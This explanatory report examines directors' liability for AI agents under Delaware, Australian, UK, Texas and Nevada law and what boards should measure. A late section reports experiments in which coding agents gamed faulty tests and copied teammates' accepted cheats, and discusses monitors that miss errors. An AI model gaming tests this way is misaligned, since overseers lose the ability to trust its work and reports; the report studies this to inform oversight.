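Blue Bell's directors and officers went to trial without D&O coverage. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) reports that insurers have paid to settle similar claims at many other companies, and attributes the difference to Blue Bell's "skimpy insurance."

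Three years after Marchand sued, the directors and officers sought coverage under the company's general liability policies, which cover accidents that injure people or damage property. The insurers refused, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Discover Property & Casualty Insurance Company v. Blue Bell Creameries USA* (2023). The court accepted that the policies covered directors acting in their roles. But Marchand alleged that they had knowingly disregarded the contamination, which is not an accident, and he wanted compensation for the company's financial losses, not for anyone's illness.

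That left them with no insurer to fund a settlement, and Delaware law prevented the company from paying for one. They would have had to use their own money to settle a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars, even though they had a good chance of winning at trial. That may be why they fought, though they may also have believed they had done nothing wrong. The invented insurer's directors would face a similar choice if they had only general liability cover.

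### AI exclusions

An AI exclusion could put the directors of a well-insured company in the same position. Most D&O policies have not mentioned AI, so they cover a claim that directors breached their duties even if the policy would not cover the underlying problem, such as copyright infringement. The D&O Diary calls this "silent AI" and gives it as one reason some insurers are considering exclusions.

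At least one insurer, W. R. Berkley, has gone further. In 2025 it drafted what it called an absolute exclusion for D and O and some other policies, which removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. It would be hard to argue that this wording doesn't cover a suit over 12,000 denials by a claims agent. The agent's decisions would be central to the case, although the directors could argue that the suit is really about their failure to monitor legal compliance, and a Delaware court would look for a narrow reading of the exclusion.

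Such an exclusion would hurt the fund as well as the directors. Ten people can rarely pay as much as an insurance company, so the fund might have to accept a small settlement or risk a trial.

For now, the directors could probably avoid the exclusion by choosing a different insurer. According to the D&O Diary's annual review, published in September 2026, AI exclusions are unlikely to become widespread while insurers are competing hard for business, but could if that competition eased. A board that has never discussed its claims agent is unlikely to have checked whether its insurance covers it, so it might discover an exclusion too late.

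## How does directors' exposure differ outside Delaware?

Australia exposes directors to the most risk of the systems compared here, because a regulator can sue them for carelessness. Texas and Nevada expose directors to the least. British directors also owe a duty of care, but shareholders rarely get to enforce it in court. At British financial firms, regulators can instead pursue the named manager responsible for a risk.

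| System | Fault required | Who normally sues | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bad faith | A shareholder, for the company | Money for the company, usually from insurers |
| Australia | Carelessness | The corporate regulator | Fines and bans from managing companies |
| UK company law | Carelessness | The company, or a shareholder with a court's permission | Money for the company |
| UK senior managers regime | Failure to take reasonable steps | Financial regulators | Fines and bans from working in finance |
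| Texas, listed companies | A breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers | A shareholder, who may need up to 3% of the shares | Money for the company |
| Nevada | A breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law | A shareholder, for the company | Money for the company |

### Australia and the Star casino case

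Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can sue any director or officer who breaches this duty. ASIC doesn't have to own shares, prove bad faith or show that the board is unfit to decide whether to sue.

In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino company. Part of the case concerned junkets, which are businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. The largest, Suncity, had links to organised crime. It accounted for A$5.9 billion of Star's turnover in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). The rest of the case concerned China UnionPay cards. UnionPay prohibited their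 use for gambling, but Star let customers gamble with them and misled its bank about it.

Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court ruled on liability in March 2026 and on penalties in June.

| Defendant | What they knew or had been told | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-executive directors | Two favourable outside reviews, a summary of a critical report, and an incomplete account of Suncity's activities | Not liable |
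| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | The full critical report, an email about suspicious cash in Suncity's gaming room, and a bank letter containing a statement he knew was false | Fined A$700,000 and banned for six years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | The cash, the report's main findings, Suncity's alleged criminal links, and the falsity of an email to the bank | Fined A$400,000 and banned for seven years |
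| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | What Suncity's staff were doing in the gaming room | Admitted liability, fined A$180,000 and banned for 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, finance chief | The bank's request for confirmation that the cards were not funding gambling | Admitted liability, fined A$60,000 and banned for nine months |

The non-executives had approved higher credit limits for two junket operators in November 2017 and February 2018. ASIC argued that they should have asked then whether Star ought to be dealing with these men at all. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) recounts that a report commissioned by the casino regulator had found Star's money-laundering controls adequate in 2016, and the money-laundering regulator's 2017 review was positive. In May 2018 the accounting firm KPMG found serious gaps in how Star vetted junkets, but the board received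 only a summary that left them out.

The directors received one specific warning, in an appendix to a 235-page board pack from December 2017, that one of the operators had reportedly been detained in China over alleged money laundering. The board paper did not draw attention to it. Lee concluded that a reasonable director would have expected managers to raise any serious problem, and called ASIC's case "clouded by hindsight".

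ASIC had also made its case harder to prove by arguing both that the executives kept information from the board and that the board should have acted on the risks. The claims against Teligent's directors in Delaware had a similar tension.

### What carelessness would add to a case about an AI agent

Australian directors may rely on managers without checking their work, unless they know of something suspicious or would have known of it if they had taken proper care. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* describes this as settled law that the Star ruling left unchanged. Delaware directors, by contrast, are not liable merely because they should have noticed a warning.

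Suppose page 180 of the hypothetical lender's board pack shows that staff had to reverse half of the hardship agent's refusals, and no director reads that far. A Delaware shareholder would struggle to prove that the directors knowingly ignored the figure, but ASIC could argue that a careful director would have read it. Star's directors argued that nobody could absorb such long packs, and Lee rejected the excuse because boards can control what managers send them. But he did not hold them liable for failing to act on the appendix, so one obscure figure might not be enough to establish liability.

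Australian directors can also breach their duty by carelessly exposing the company to a violation of law, which lawyers call "stepping stone" liability. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Cassimatis (No 8)*, Edelman (2016) held a couple liable on this basis even though they were the only shareholders of the financial advice firm they ran. The Star case did not depend on a violation by the company, but a case over unlawful refusals by an AI agent easily could.

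ASIC would still have to specify what the lender's directors should have done about the agent, and when. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) explains that ASIC lost against the non-executives because it could not show that a reasonable director with their knowledge would have taken the particular steps it listed. The court did not review the board's governance in general. ASIC could more easily prove that the lender's board should have demanded an independent test of the agent after a certain report than that it should have shut the agent down.

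The ruling clearing Star's directors is weak evidence that the board governed well. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, wrote that clearing them "did not involve any endorsement" of the board's governance. He saw little sign of vigilant directors asking hard questions. A regulator with a better-designed case might have won on similar facts.

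The executives were in a much worse position because they had the information. Martin received a report in June 2019 stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises" and did not pass it on. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that she removed information about Suncity from a draft board paper. Lee rejected her claim that she had to tell the board only what it asked for. A chief AI officer in Australia who removes an agent's failures from a board paper could expect a similar ruling, and ASIC would not need to prove bad faith.

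Bekier tried to rely on Australia's version of the business judgment rule to defend his dealings with the junkets. The defense failed, as it would in Delaware, because he testified that he had not considered the matter.

### Fines and bans

A Delaware settlement compensates the company, while the Australian penalties go to the government and, according to Lee, are mainly meant to deter. Insurance weakens that deterrent less than it does in Delaware, because a ban applies no matter who pays the legal bills. Bekier told the court that recruiters in several countries considered his career as a senior executive over. Lee noted that insurance commonly covers defence costs and may cover some liabilities, but neither executive gave detailed evidence of who had paid theirs.

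The process also burdens directors who win. The seven non-executives spent more than three years as defendants. ASIC will not appeal their victory, but its *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) records that both executives appealed on July 14. Neilson's *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (2026) reports that Martin disputes that a reasonable officer had to inform the board, and that Bekier also argues that his penalty is out of line with those of his colleagues. The appeals could change how much Australian law expects executives to report.

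### Directors who read AI summaries

The Star case did not involve AI, but Lee discussed directors who use it to get through their board papers, in remarks that do not bind other courts. He complained that the board pack had grown from a modest bundle into "an electronic publishing project", as quoted in *AI and board reporting* from the Australian Institute of Company Directors. He accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings and saw nothing inherently wrong with it. He objected to directors quietly relying on AI summaries without a policy agreed by the board. They must still read the papers and form their own judgement.

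The appendix in Star's 2017 pack illustrates the danger. An AI tool asked to summarise 235 pages could easily leave out a single line about an operator's detention, as the managers' own paper did. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth interprets the case as being about whether a company's information systems alert directors to serious risks in time, and it counts AI among those systems. That interpretation goes further than Lee's decision, but it is sensible advice for a board whose managers use AI to report on their AI agents.

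In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, a smaller Australian case described in Mark Neely's *AI in the boardroom* (2026), two directors of a private company asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution. The judge found that the two had treated the third director oppressively as a shareholder. As Neely acknowledges, neither ruling makes a board liable for using a summary tool.

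### The British duty of care

Under section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonable person doing their job. Any special knowledge they have raises the standard, so a director with a background in machine learning would have to use it. A British company cannot adopt an exculpation clause, because section 232 voids any provision that exempts directors from liability for negligence. As written, UK law would leave the lender's directors much more exposed than Delaware law would.

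Shareholders in England rarely get far with derivative claims against directors. They need a judge's permission to continue, and the judge must refuse it if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim, or if the shareholders have validly approved the conduct. The loser also normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, which makes a speculative suit expensive.

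In the UK, the government can ask a court to disqualify unfit directors even if shareholders don't act, and it usually does so after a company has failed. After the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings bank with unauthorised trades in 1995, a court disqualified three of the bank's former directors for failing to supervise properly. It held that directors may delegate a job but must still oversee whoever does it. The same reasoning would probably apply when directors delegate a job to an AI agent.

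*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines a separate duty, to act in the company's best interests, and concludes that decisions to adopt AI are "pretty watertight" against challenge under it. Judges prefer to leave questions of business strategy, such as whether to use AI, to directors. Courts in the UK and Ireland mostly ask whether directors honestly believed they were helping the company, not whether they were right. The rules on derivative claims are also a "procedural sieve" that lets few cases through. The article considers this protection helpful, since a company can lose money by adopting AI too early or too late.

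It identifies some exceptions. A court could intervene if directors never considered the company's interests, used AI for an unlawful purpose or acted in bad faith. In one example, the head of a board's technology committee knows that an audit found problems with an AI system but says nothing, and the board approves a wider roll-out. That silence would be a failure of good faith, even though the other directors made an honest decision.

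The argument is convincing for the decision to deploy an agent but doesn't settle directors' liability for overseeing it afterwards. A board that sensibly approves the hardship agent and then ignores it for two years has a duty of care problem, and the article suggests that claims about inaction belong under that duty. In Australia, the regulator's claims don't have to pass that screening.

### Named managers in British finance

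British financial firms are also subject to the senior managers regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis because regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

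Regulators have already used this approach after a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many were locked out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not obtaining enough assurance that the supplier running the platform was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that an AI agent works could make a similar mistake.

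If the lender were a British bank, its regulator could start with the manager whose statement of responsibilities covered the hardship agent, rather than reconstruct what ten directors knew. The regime has no separate post for AI. The head of operations is usually responsible for technology, while the head of lending may be responsible for how the bank treats borrowers. A firm that never decides which of them is responsible for the agent would recreate the problem the regime was meant to solve. Regulators have fined few senior managers, so the regime's main effect may be on how firms assign work.

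### How Texas and Nevada protect directors

Texas passed Senate Bill 29 in May 2025 to compete with Delaware for companies. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) states that recent changes in Delaware had raised costs and risks for business. Senate Bill 29 protects directors of listed companies.

The first is a higher standard of fault. Winstead's *Texas Codifies Business Judgment Rule and Reforms Derivative Actions* explains that a claimant must prove a breach of duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A board that kept the hardship agent running after learning that it broke the law might still be liable. If the board never set up any reporting, it has a better defence than in Delaware, because it could argue that it did not know of any violation and intended no misconduct. A judge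 might answer that deliberately neglecting a known duty is intentional misconduct, but it is uncertain how Texas courts will treat this kind of neglect.

According to Sidley, Texas also lets a listed company set a minimum holding of up to 3% of its stock for bringing a derivative suit, though shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. The shareholder in the lender example owned 1% and would need others to join the suit if the minimum were 3%. At the largest companies, the investors who own 3% are mostly big fund managers, which seldom bring such suits.

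A shareholder suit involving Southwest Airlines shows how the threshold works. On April 28, 2025, Vladimir Gusinsky demanded that the board take action over its decision to stop carrying bags for free. The new law took effect on May 14, and Southwest adopted a 3% threshold two days later, according to The Texas Lawbook. Gusinsky then sued. He owned 100 of about 491 million shares and needed nearly 15 million to meet the threshold, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026.

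Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* notes that the judge treated the suit as starting with the complaint, not the earlier demand letter. On that reasoning, a Texas company could learn that its AI agent had caused a disaster, adopt an ownership threshold the same week and block small shareholders who had not yet sued. This is one trial court's ruling, so other judges may disagree.

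Finally, Texas restricts access to the records that shareholders rely on in Delaware. According to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Texas Mean Business* (2025), a listed company can refuse a books-and-records demand connected with a derivative suit. The Texas Legislature preserved discovery once a suit is under way, but a shareholder who suspects the board never discussed an AI agent would have to sue before seeing the minutes that could prove it.

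Nevada has a similar standard of fault but no percentage threshold. The standard is much older than the state's 2025 reforms, which mainly limited the duties of controlling shareholders and let companies opt out of jury trials. In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that directors must have known their conduct was wrongful to be liable, so even gross negligence was not enough. The directors in that case, who ran an insurer, had allegedly relied on poor information from managers. A board whose AI agent fails is likely to offer the same defence.

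### Companies that leave Delaware

Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and Coinbase did the same in 2025, while Dropbox and The Trade Desk moved to Nevada. Delaware's oversight rule does not govern what these boards do after the move. All four are technology companies, which are likely to use AI agents early and heavily.

Directors can still be liable for their conduct before a company leaves Delaware, because Section 266 of the state's corporation law preserves any personal liability incurred before the company converted. If the lender moved to Texas in the third month of the hardship agent's five-month failure, Delaware law would apply to the directors' conduct before the move and Texas law to their conduct afterward. It is less clear whether a Texas ownership threshold could block a suit over the earlier months.

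Shareholders will struggle to block a company's move out of Delaware on the ground that it protects directors. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed Tripadvisor's plan to reincorporate in Nevada under the forgiving business judgment rule, because the directors were not trying to escape any existing or threatened claim. A board that moved just after an AI agent's failure came to light would find the move harder to defend.

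The departures have so far reduced the reach of Delaware's rule only slightly, because most of the largest American companies are still incorporated there. They may matter more through the pressure they put on Delaware. Its 2025 reform left the oversight standard to judges, a case-by-case approach that SMU CGI's *Texas Corporate Law* contrasts with the procedures Texas wrote into its statute. If more large companies leave, Delaware's legislature could also weaken the oversight duty, which would affect far more boards than the moves themselves.

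## What would a board need to know about its company's AI agents?

A board would need to know which agents the company runs, what each can do without a person's approval, how much damage each could cause before someone stops it, and how often each makes mistakes. Delaware law requires only a good-faith attempt at a reporting system and doesn't prescribe this list, so directors could probably satisfy a court with much less information than they would need to control the risk.

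### An inventory with limits and losses

MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* (2026), a law firm's alert for directors, advises boards to ask managers for a company-wide inventory of AI, including features built into vendors' products and tools that employees adopt without permission. Managers may struggle to produce such an inventory. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April, and 70% said that teams in the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, according to Georgia CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026). IBM has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tools for governing AI.

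A list of names would not help directors much. For the invented insurer, whose claims agent wrongly denied 12,000 storm claims, a useful inventory might look like this:

| Agent | What it does without approval | Law it could break | Largest loss before someone stops it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Denies storm claims | The duty to investigate claims properly | About $70 million | Head of claims |
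| Invoice agent | Pays up to 50 invoices a day, each of up to $10,000 | Sanctions rules | $500,000, plus any fines | Any finance manager on duty |
| Scheduling agent | Books visits by roof inspectors | None likely | Minor | Any office manager |

Managers can estimate the largest loss by multiplying how many actions an agent takes each day, what each could cost, and how many days could pass before anyone noticed a fault. Suppose the claims agent denies 20,000 claims a quarter, or about 220 a day, and a wrongly denied claim costs about $11,000 to put right. If every denial were wrong and staff checked the agent's work once a month, the bill could reach about $70 million. Weekly checks would cut it to about $17 million. The estimate is crude, but directors can see from it that finding faults sooner would reduce the risk, even if the agent stayed the same.

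The last column matters because several people may be able to switch off an agent without any of them believing they are allowed to. The insurer's head of claims might also hesitate to stop an agent that is saving the department money, so a second person outside that department should have the same power.

### Errors, near misses and tests

Directors also need to know how the agents are performing. One measure is the number of near misses, which are errors caught before they do harm, such as a wrongful denial that a clerk spots before the letter goes out. A rise in near misses may mean that the agent is getting worse or that staff are checking more carefully, and a fall to zero may mean that staff have stopped checking. The count is therefore only useful alongside the number of cases that staff checked.

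The report should also give the date of the test, the version of the agent tested, and whether the test used cases that the agent's developers had not seen. An agent can do very well on old claims that its developers used to adjust it and still misread new ones.

Some events should reach the board before the next quarterly report. MoFo suggests that boards define which events trigger immediate notice, such as a regulator's inquiry, serious harm to customers or a major model failure, and decide who must notify the board and how quickly. Boeing aimed to notify its board of significant safety incidents within 24 hours. The insurer could add triggers for an agent that acts outside its permitted limits, a failed attempt to stop an agent, and an error rate above a fixed level. With fixed thresholds, the managers responsible for a problem don't decide whether to tell the board. Leaving that decision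 to them was the weakness at Blue Bell and Teligent.

With a numerical threshold, a board can learn of a problem quickly. Suppose reviewers check 100 random denials each week and must alert the board if more than five are wrong. If the true error rate is 12%, there is about a 98% chance that they will have to alert the board in the first week.

### Two reports on the same quarter

Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly denied 2,400 claims in the first quarter of the fault, 4,000 in the second and 5,600 in the third, as storms damaged more old roofs. At the end of the second quarter, managers could have given the board either of these reports, and every line of both would be true.

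| Policy report | Outcome report |
|---|---|
| The company adopted a new AI policy and updated four procedures. | Reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen denials and found 80 wrong (20%), up from 12% last quarter. |
| 97% of claims staff completed AI training. | Customers challenged 1,000 denials and staff overturned 250 (25%), up from 10% last quarter. |
| The AI ethics committee met three times. | In a drill, staff stopped the agent in 40 minutes. |
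| The vendor renewed its security certificate. | A pricing fault in May lasted 15 days. Staff took nine days to notice it and six more to stop the agent. |

Directors who read the policy report would learn that someone is responsible for AI and that staff have had some training. That information can matter legally where a rule requires a trained person to supervise the system. But the directors would learn nothing about the 4,000 wrongful denials.

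Directors could work out from the outcome report that a 20% error rate means about 4,000 wrongful denials. Reviewers checked only 400 cases, so the true figure could reasonably be between about 3,200 and 4,800, but even the low end would be alarming. Only 250 of the errors were successfully challenged. Most customers who were wrongly denied never complained, so a board that received only the appeals figures would badly underestimate the problem.

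Staff could switch off the agent in 40 minutes, but during a real fault they took six days to do so after noticing it. The delay suggests that they were unsure who could give the order or reluctant to give it, which a drill would be unlikely to reveal.

The outcome report would still omit customers who gave up before the agent reached a decision and claims that it wrongly paid. An average can also hide where the errors are. If claims for old roofs accounted for 30% of the denials and all of the errors, two-thirds of those denials were wrong, and a breakdown by type of claim would have shown the directors the cause. The reviewers might also share the agent's mistake. If they worked from the same misleading guidance on old roofs, they would approve its wrongful denials. They should work from the insurance policy itself and reach their own decision before they see the agent's.

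Even with these gaps, a board that stopped the agent as soon as it read the second outcome report would have prevented all 5,600 wrongful denials in the third quarter and saved about $60 million in payments to policyholders. If directors had read the report and done nothing, shareholders would have had good evidence for a red-flag claim. Managers and directors may therefore have a legal incentive to prefer the policy report.

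### Three months is a long time for an agent

Boards adopted quarterly reporting at a time when most of a company's mistakes happened at the speed of human work. In the second quarter, the insurer's agent made about 44 wrongful denials a day. If a fault like this began the day after a board meeting, the directors would first see it in figures three months later, after the insurer had wrongly withheld about $43 million in payments.

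Monthly meetings would help a little, but directors cannot supervise an agent daily, and the law doesn't require them to. They can decide in advance what should happen between meetings. For example, a rule that the agent must stop whenever its sampled error rate passes 5% would protect customers within days, and the board could then discuss the fault on its normal schedule.

Agents can also change between board reports without anyone at the company deciding that they should. Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink the AI Governance Gap* (2026), by lawyers at Alston & Bird, warns that vendors can sometimes update their models or alter their policies without the customer's prior approval. Suppose the insurer tested its agent in January and found errors in 2% of cases, and the vendor replaced the underlying model in March. The January result in the June board report would describe a system the company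 no longer uses. The board should ask whether managers retest an agent after every update, and whether the vendor has to tell them about each one.

The vendor is unlikely to pay for the damage. In a guest post for The D&O Diary, Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee. If the insurer paid $50,000 a month for its claims agent, that cap would cover 0.025% of its $200 million loss.

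### When one AI system monitors another

Nobody could read all 20,000 denials, so the insurer might use a second AI system to check the first and report suspicious decisions to managers. Pierluigi Matera, who teaches corporate law at Boston University, considers this kind of arrangement in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026). He argues that AI differs from earlier office technology because it helps determine which risks people in the company hear about. Directors may see no red flags because nothing is wrong, or because the monitoring system cannot detect this kind of problem.

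For example, the insurer's monitoring system might check whether each denial cites a valid policy clause. Every wrongful denial would pass, because the old-roof exclusion is a real clause that the agent has misread. The board's quarterly report would contain no alerts about the company's largest legal problem.

Matera does not think this blind spot alone should make directors liable. A board "cannot consciously disregard a warning that never materializes", and punishing it for missing one would turn the duty of oversight into a negligence rule. The B. Riley ruling supports his view because it required actual knowledge. A reporting-system claim would probably fail too, because the insurer had a monitoring system, even though that system missed the problem.

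Liability becomes more plausible once directors learn that the monitoring system itself is unreliable. Matera lists possible signs of this, which he calls secondary red flags, including a fall in alerts for no obvious reason and results that conflict with reports from regulators, whistleblowers or other outsiders. If alerts about the claims agent fell from 300 to 90 in a quarter while complaints to the state insurance regulator doubled, the directors would have good reason to doubt the alerts. Bafus and colleagues similarly recommend that boards compare the risks an AI system flags with those raised by auditors, regulators and the company's ordinary controls.

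But this part of the argument is a prediction about how courts will reason. Matera cites *Stone v. Ritter* in support and says it was decided on directors' failure to respond to repeated violations, but the court in that case upheld the dismissal of the claim. Secondary red flags are also easy to explain away. Alerts may fall because managers fixed the problem, and complaints may rise because a storm produced more claims. A court that saw only "yellow flags" in Boeing's reports of faulty work might well see the same in a declining number of alerts, unless someone had told the directors what the decline meant.

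The company can test its monitoring system by planting known errors among the agent's decisions and counting how many the system finds. If staff insert 50 wrongful denials and the system flags 20, it is missing 60% of errors of that kind, and the board can allow for that when it reads the system's other figures.

### Failures that spread between agents

An inventory that lists each agent's risk separately treats their failures as unrelated. Suppose ten agents each have a 7% chance of breaking a rule in a given month. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that five or more break it in the same month is about 1 in 3,200. A board could reasonably ignore a risk that small, but the figure doesn't apply if the agents copy each other.

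Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on this kind of copying among 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade it to write code just to satisfy the test, and told it to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams where they could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

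In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among AI agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a teammate's cheat went on to cheat. A board told only that the company's reviewer had caught over 99% of violations would have been reassured while cheating was still spreading.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents. In the first round after the cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, which is a reason to check agents' work against hidden tests before other agents can see it.

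These results come from programming tasks, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. When agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. So although the experiments show that agents which behave well in separate tests can fail when they work together, they don't show how often misconduct would spread among agents that handle insurance claims.

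The inventory should therefore record which agents use the same model, read the same records or check each other's work. Suppose the insurer had six claims agents that all learned from a shared file of completed cases. If one found that it could close cases faster by wrongly marking documents as missing, the others might copy it, so the directors would do better to treat the six as one large risk.

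### What boards do now

Most boards discuss AI, but few have told managers what to measure. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 62% of 146 respondents said their full board had set aside time to discuss AI. Only 27% said their board had written AI into a committee's charter, and 23% said it had audited where the company was using AI. About nine boards (6%) had set metrics for managers' reports, so few could have demanded anything like the outcome report.

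The problem extends beyond AI. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), which had 192 respondents, 92% of them independent directors, found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reported in October that directors had a low opinion of the information behind their companies' AI strategies.

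Only 26% of boards discuss AI at every meeting, according to a survey of 772 directors and executives worldwide reported in Content Engine's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*. The share was 63% among organisations with high returns from AI and 13% among those with low returns. This doesn't prove that the discussions raised the returns, because boards may talk more about projects that are going well.

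Studies of what companies disclose about AI oversight report very different figures, mainly because they cover companies of different sizes. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) examined 3,048 American companies, many of them small, and found that 8% disclosed any board oversight of AI and 9% had an AI policy. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) found that just over half of the large companies in the S&P 100 disclosed board oversight, and fewer than a third disclosed both oversight and a policy. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reported that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee.

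These figures leave out boards that oversee AI without saying so publicly, and the figures are rising. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) found that about 21% of Russell 1000 companies had an AI policy, up from 15% a year earlier. In Europe, about 70% of large companies disclosed board oversight of AI.

Few boards have AI expertise, and they are not trying very hard to recruit it. ISS found a director with specialised AI skills at 16% of companies, and two or more at only 4%. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. But only 27% rated specialised expertise in any field as very important in their next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

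A company can assign responsibility for AI risk at board level and still not change its policies or controls after an incident. In September 2026, IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at large companies in eight European and Middle Eastern countries. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that eight in ten said an AI incident, such as an agent failure or a data exposure, had reached the board or top executives in the past year. The question combined the two groups, so some of these incidents may never have reached a director. A Korean news report on the survey, *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026), adds that 98% of companies had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 40% of those that had an incident changed their AI policies or controls afterwards.

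### Whose advice boards receive

Advice from director associations and consultants tends to begin with strategy. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for NACD, opens with companies' uncertainty about whether AI will pay for itself, and mentions competition and the cost of investment alongside AI's risks. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* recommends six actions. Four concern strategy, staff and the move to a workforce of people and agents, and two concern risks, controls and monitoring results.

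Law firms usually begin with the danger of a lawsuit. WilmerHale partners contributed to EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026), a self-described blueprint for "safeguarding against liability". Alston & Bird's lawyers recommend an inventory, a responsible committee with regular reports, and directors who understand the technology. The advice is sensible, but law firms gain business when directors worry about liability, and MoFo's alert also advertises the firm's own event for boards. Meson, who doesn't work for a law firm, goes further than most of them by arguing that directors' personal exposure begins before a company switches on an AI tool. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that liability requires bad faith.

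MoFo nevertheless offers the most useful list of what to include in a report. The list includes error rates, customer complaints, incidents, and unfinished repairs and whether they are overdue. MoFo also recommends independent checks that controls exist "in practice, not just on paper". But the list also includes training completion and compliance with policies, so a manager could fill most of a report with those and leave out errors. It omits who can stop an agent and how long that takes, although 29% of the executives in IBM's September survey said that companies need to be able to halt agents immediately across the whole business.

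Investors' advisers may push boards towards the weaker kind of report. InvestorDaily reports that ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, considers a formal AI policy a better sign of maturity than a board's responsibility for AI, because a policy makes oversight "actionable and tangible". By that measure, the insurer would have been rated as more mature if it had adopted a policy, even in the quarter when its agent wrongly denied 4,000 claims.

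## Why might liability produce documentation instead of safety controls?

Judges can read a board's minutes but can hardly tell whether a company's controls over its AI agents work. A dollar spent on records may therefore do more to protect directors from a suit than a dollar spent on controls, even though only the controls make the agent less likely to harm anyone. Liability could still improve safety if it brings problems to the attention of people who will fix them, or if it changes what directors think their job requires.

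### What records and controls are worth

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the invented insurer's claims agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $200 million failure. If it does, shareholders sue, and their suit has a 30% chance of surviving the directors' motion to dismiss. A suit that survives costs the directors and their insurers $60 million in settlement and legal fees. The expected cost of liability is therefore 4% × 30% × $60 million, or $0.72 million a year.

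The company can spend $0.3 million a year on records, such as an AI policy, a committee charter and careful minutes. These don't change the agent, but they cut the chance that a suit survives a motion to dismiss from 30% to 5%. The company can also spend $3 million a year on controls, such as staff who check random denials and can stop the agent quickly. Controls halve the chance of a failure but leave a suit's chance of survival at 30%, because the judge learns little about them when deciding the motion.

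| Choice | Yearly cost | Chance of failure | Chance a suit survives | Expected liability | Company's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | 30% | $0.72 million | $8 million |
| Records | $0.3 million | 4% | 5% | $0.12 million | $8 million |
| Controls | $3 million | 2% | 30% | $0.36 million | $4 million |
| Both | $3.3 million | 2% | 5% | $0.06 million | $4 million |

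Records reduce expected liability by $0.60 million, or $2 for every dollar spent. Controls reduce it by $0.36 million, or 12 cents for every dollar. Directors who cared only about lawsuits would pay for the records but not the controls. The records also remove most of the legal reason to pay for controls, because once the records exist, controls would reduce expected liability by only another $0.06 million.

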